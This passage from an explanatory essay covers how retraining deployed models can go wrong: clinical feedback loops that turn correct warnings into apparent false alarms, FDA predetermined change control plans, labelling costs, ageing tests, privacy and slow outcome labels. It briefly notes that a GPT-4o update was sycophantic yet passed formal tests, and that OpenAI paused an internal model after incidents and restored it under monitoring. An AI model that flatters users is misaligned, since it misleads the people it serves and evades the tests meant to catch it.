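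### Feedback loops in clinical data

In the customer-request example, the model's prediction doesn't affect which category is right, but in medicine a prediction can change what happens to the patient, and so change the data for the next round of retraining.

A hypothetical model warns doctors when a patient is likely to deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 80 of these and 90 others. Doctors treat everyone it flags, which prevents 60 of the 80 deteriorations.

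| Illustrative figures | Without extra treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 170 | 20 of 170 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 830 | 20 of 830 |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| Precision | 47% | 12% |

The model's warnings kept 60 patients from deteriorating, so the records make those correct warnings look like false alarms. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will greatly underestimate how dangerous the warning signs are. It may then stop flagging such patients, and doctors who rely on it may not treat them in time. A held-out test won't reveal the problem if its cases come from the same records.

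Labels can also become less reliable when a doctor sees the model's suggestion before recording a diagnosis. If the doctor accepts a wrong suggestion, it enters the records as the correct answer, and retraining on those records teaches the model to repeat the mistake. George Adam and colleagues warned in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020) that feedback loops between models and future data can make the models worse. In 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated predictions for intensive-care patients and found that retraining after deployment could reduce performance.

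Hospitals can reduce the distortion by recording which patients the model flagged and what treatment they received, then comparing similar patients who were treated differently. This works poorly if doctors treat nearly everyone the model flags. Withholding warnings for a random group would give cleaner data but could harm those patients. For diagnoses, a second doctor who hasn't seen the model's suggestion can label a sample of cases.

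#### Approving updates in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. A 2022 law created an alternative for planned updates, called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device, and the maker can then release updates that follow it without a new application each time. The agency's guidance of December 2024 for AI-enabled devices asks for three things:

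- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with performance criteria set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will control those risks

If an update fails the criteria or goes beyond the planned changes, the maker can't release it under the plan. Setting criteria in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. But the criteria cover only faults that somebody anticipated. The GPT-4o update did well on its formal tests, and a similar plan with no test for sycophancy would have allowed its release. The criteria also depend on the labels in the test data, and treatment may have distorted those labels.

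### The costs of a continuing loop

Expert labels can easily cost more than the retraining itself. Pioneer Agent's work on the customer requests took about an hour and cost an estimated $3.48, but an answer key supplied all the labels. Atreja and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't directly help a deployment that lacks systematic quality checks.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused an internal model after incidents and later restored access with added monitoring. This feedback loop was manual, with people reviewing the failures and deciding when to stop using the model and when to allow it again. Monitoring can catch a repeat of the same behaviour even if the model still tends towards it, but someone must keep checking the alerts.

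**Ageing tests.** Users' requests change over time, so an old test becomes less representative. It also becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on the same 500 cases, and each has a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 92.5% on average, by luck. *Thomson* (2026) reduces this problem by monitoring forgetting with one set of tests during training and reporting final performance on another. The second set also becomes less reliable once developers start using its results to choose between versions.

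**Privacy.** Developers can't train on every conversation, because some users opt out and business contracts often forbid it. They may therefore never label errors that occur mainly in those conversations. Deleting a conversation from a database doesn't remove its effect on the model's weights. A developer can leave the conversation out by repeating the training from a base model.

OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days because the change in behaviour was easy to see. Other tasks take much longer to judge. The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives examples such as building a business or winning a court case, where the outcome may take months or years. A developer also can't replay such a case thousands of times to find out which action made the difference.

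Errors continue while the developer waits for labels. If a fault affects one in 1,000 answers and a system gives a million answers a day, the fault produces 30,000 wrong answers in a month. The labels may also be out of date when they arrive. If the developer updates the model monthly and outcomes take six months, each label describes a model several versions old.
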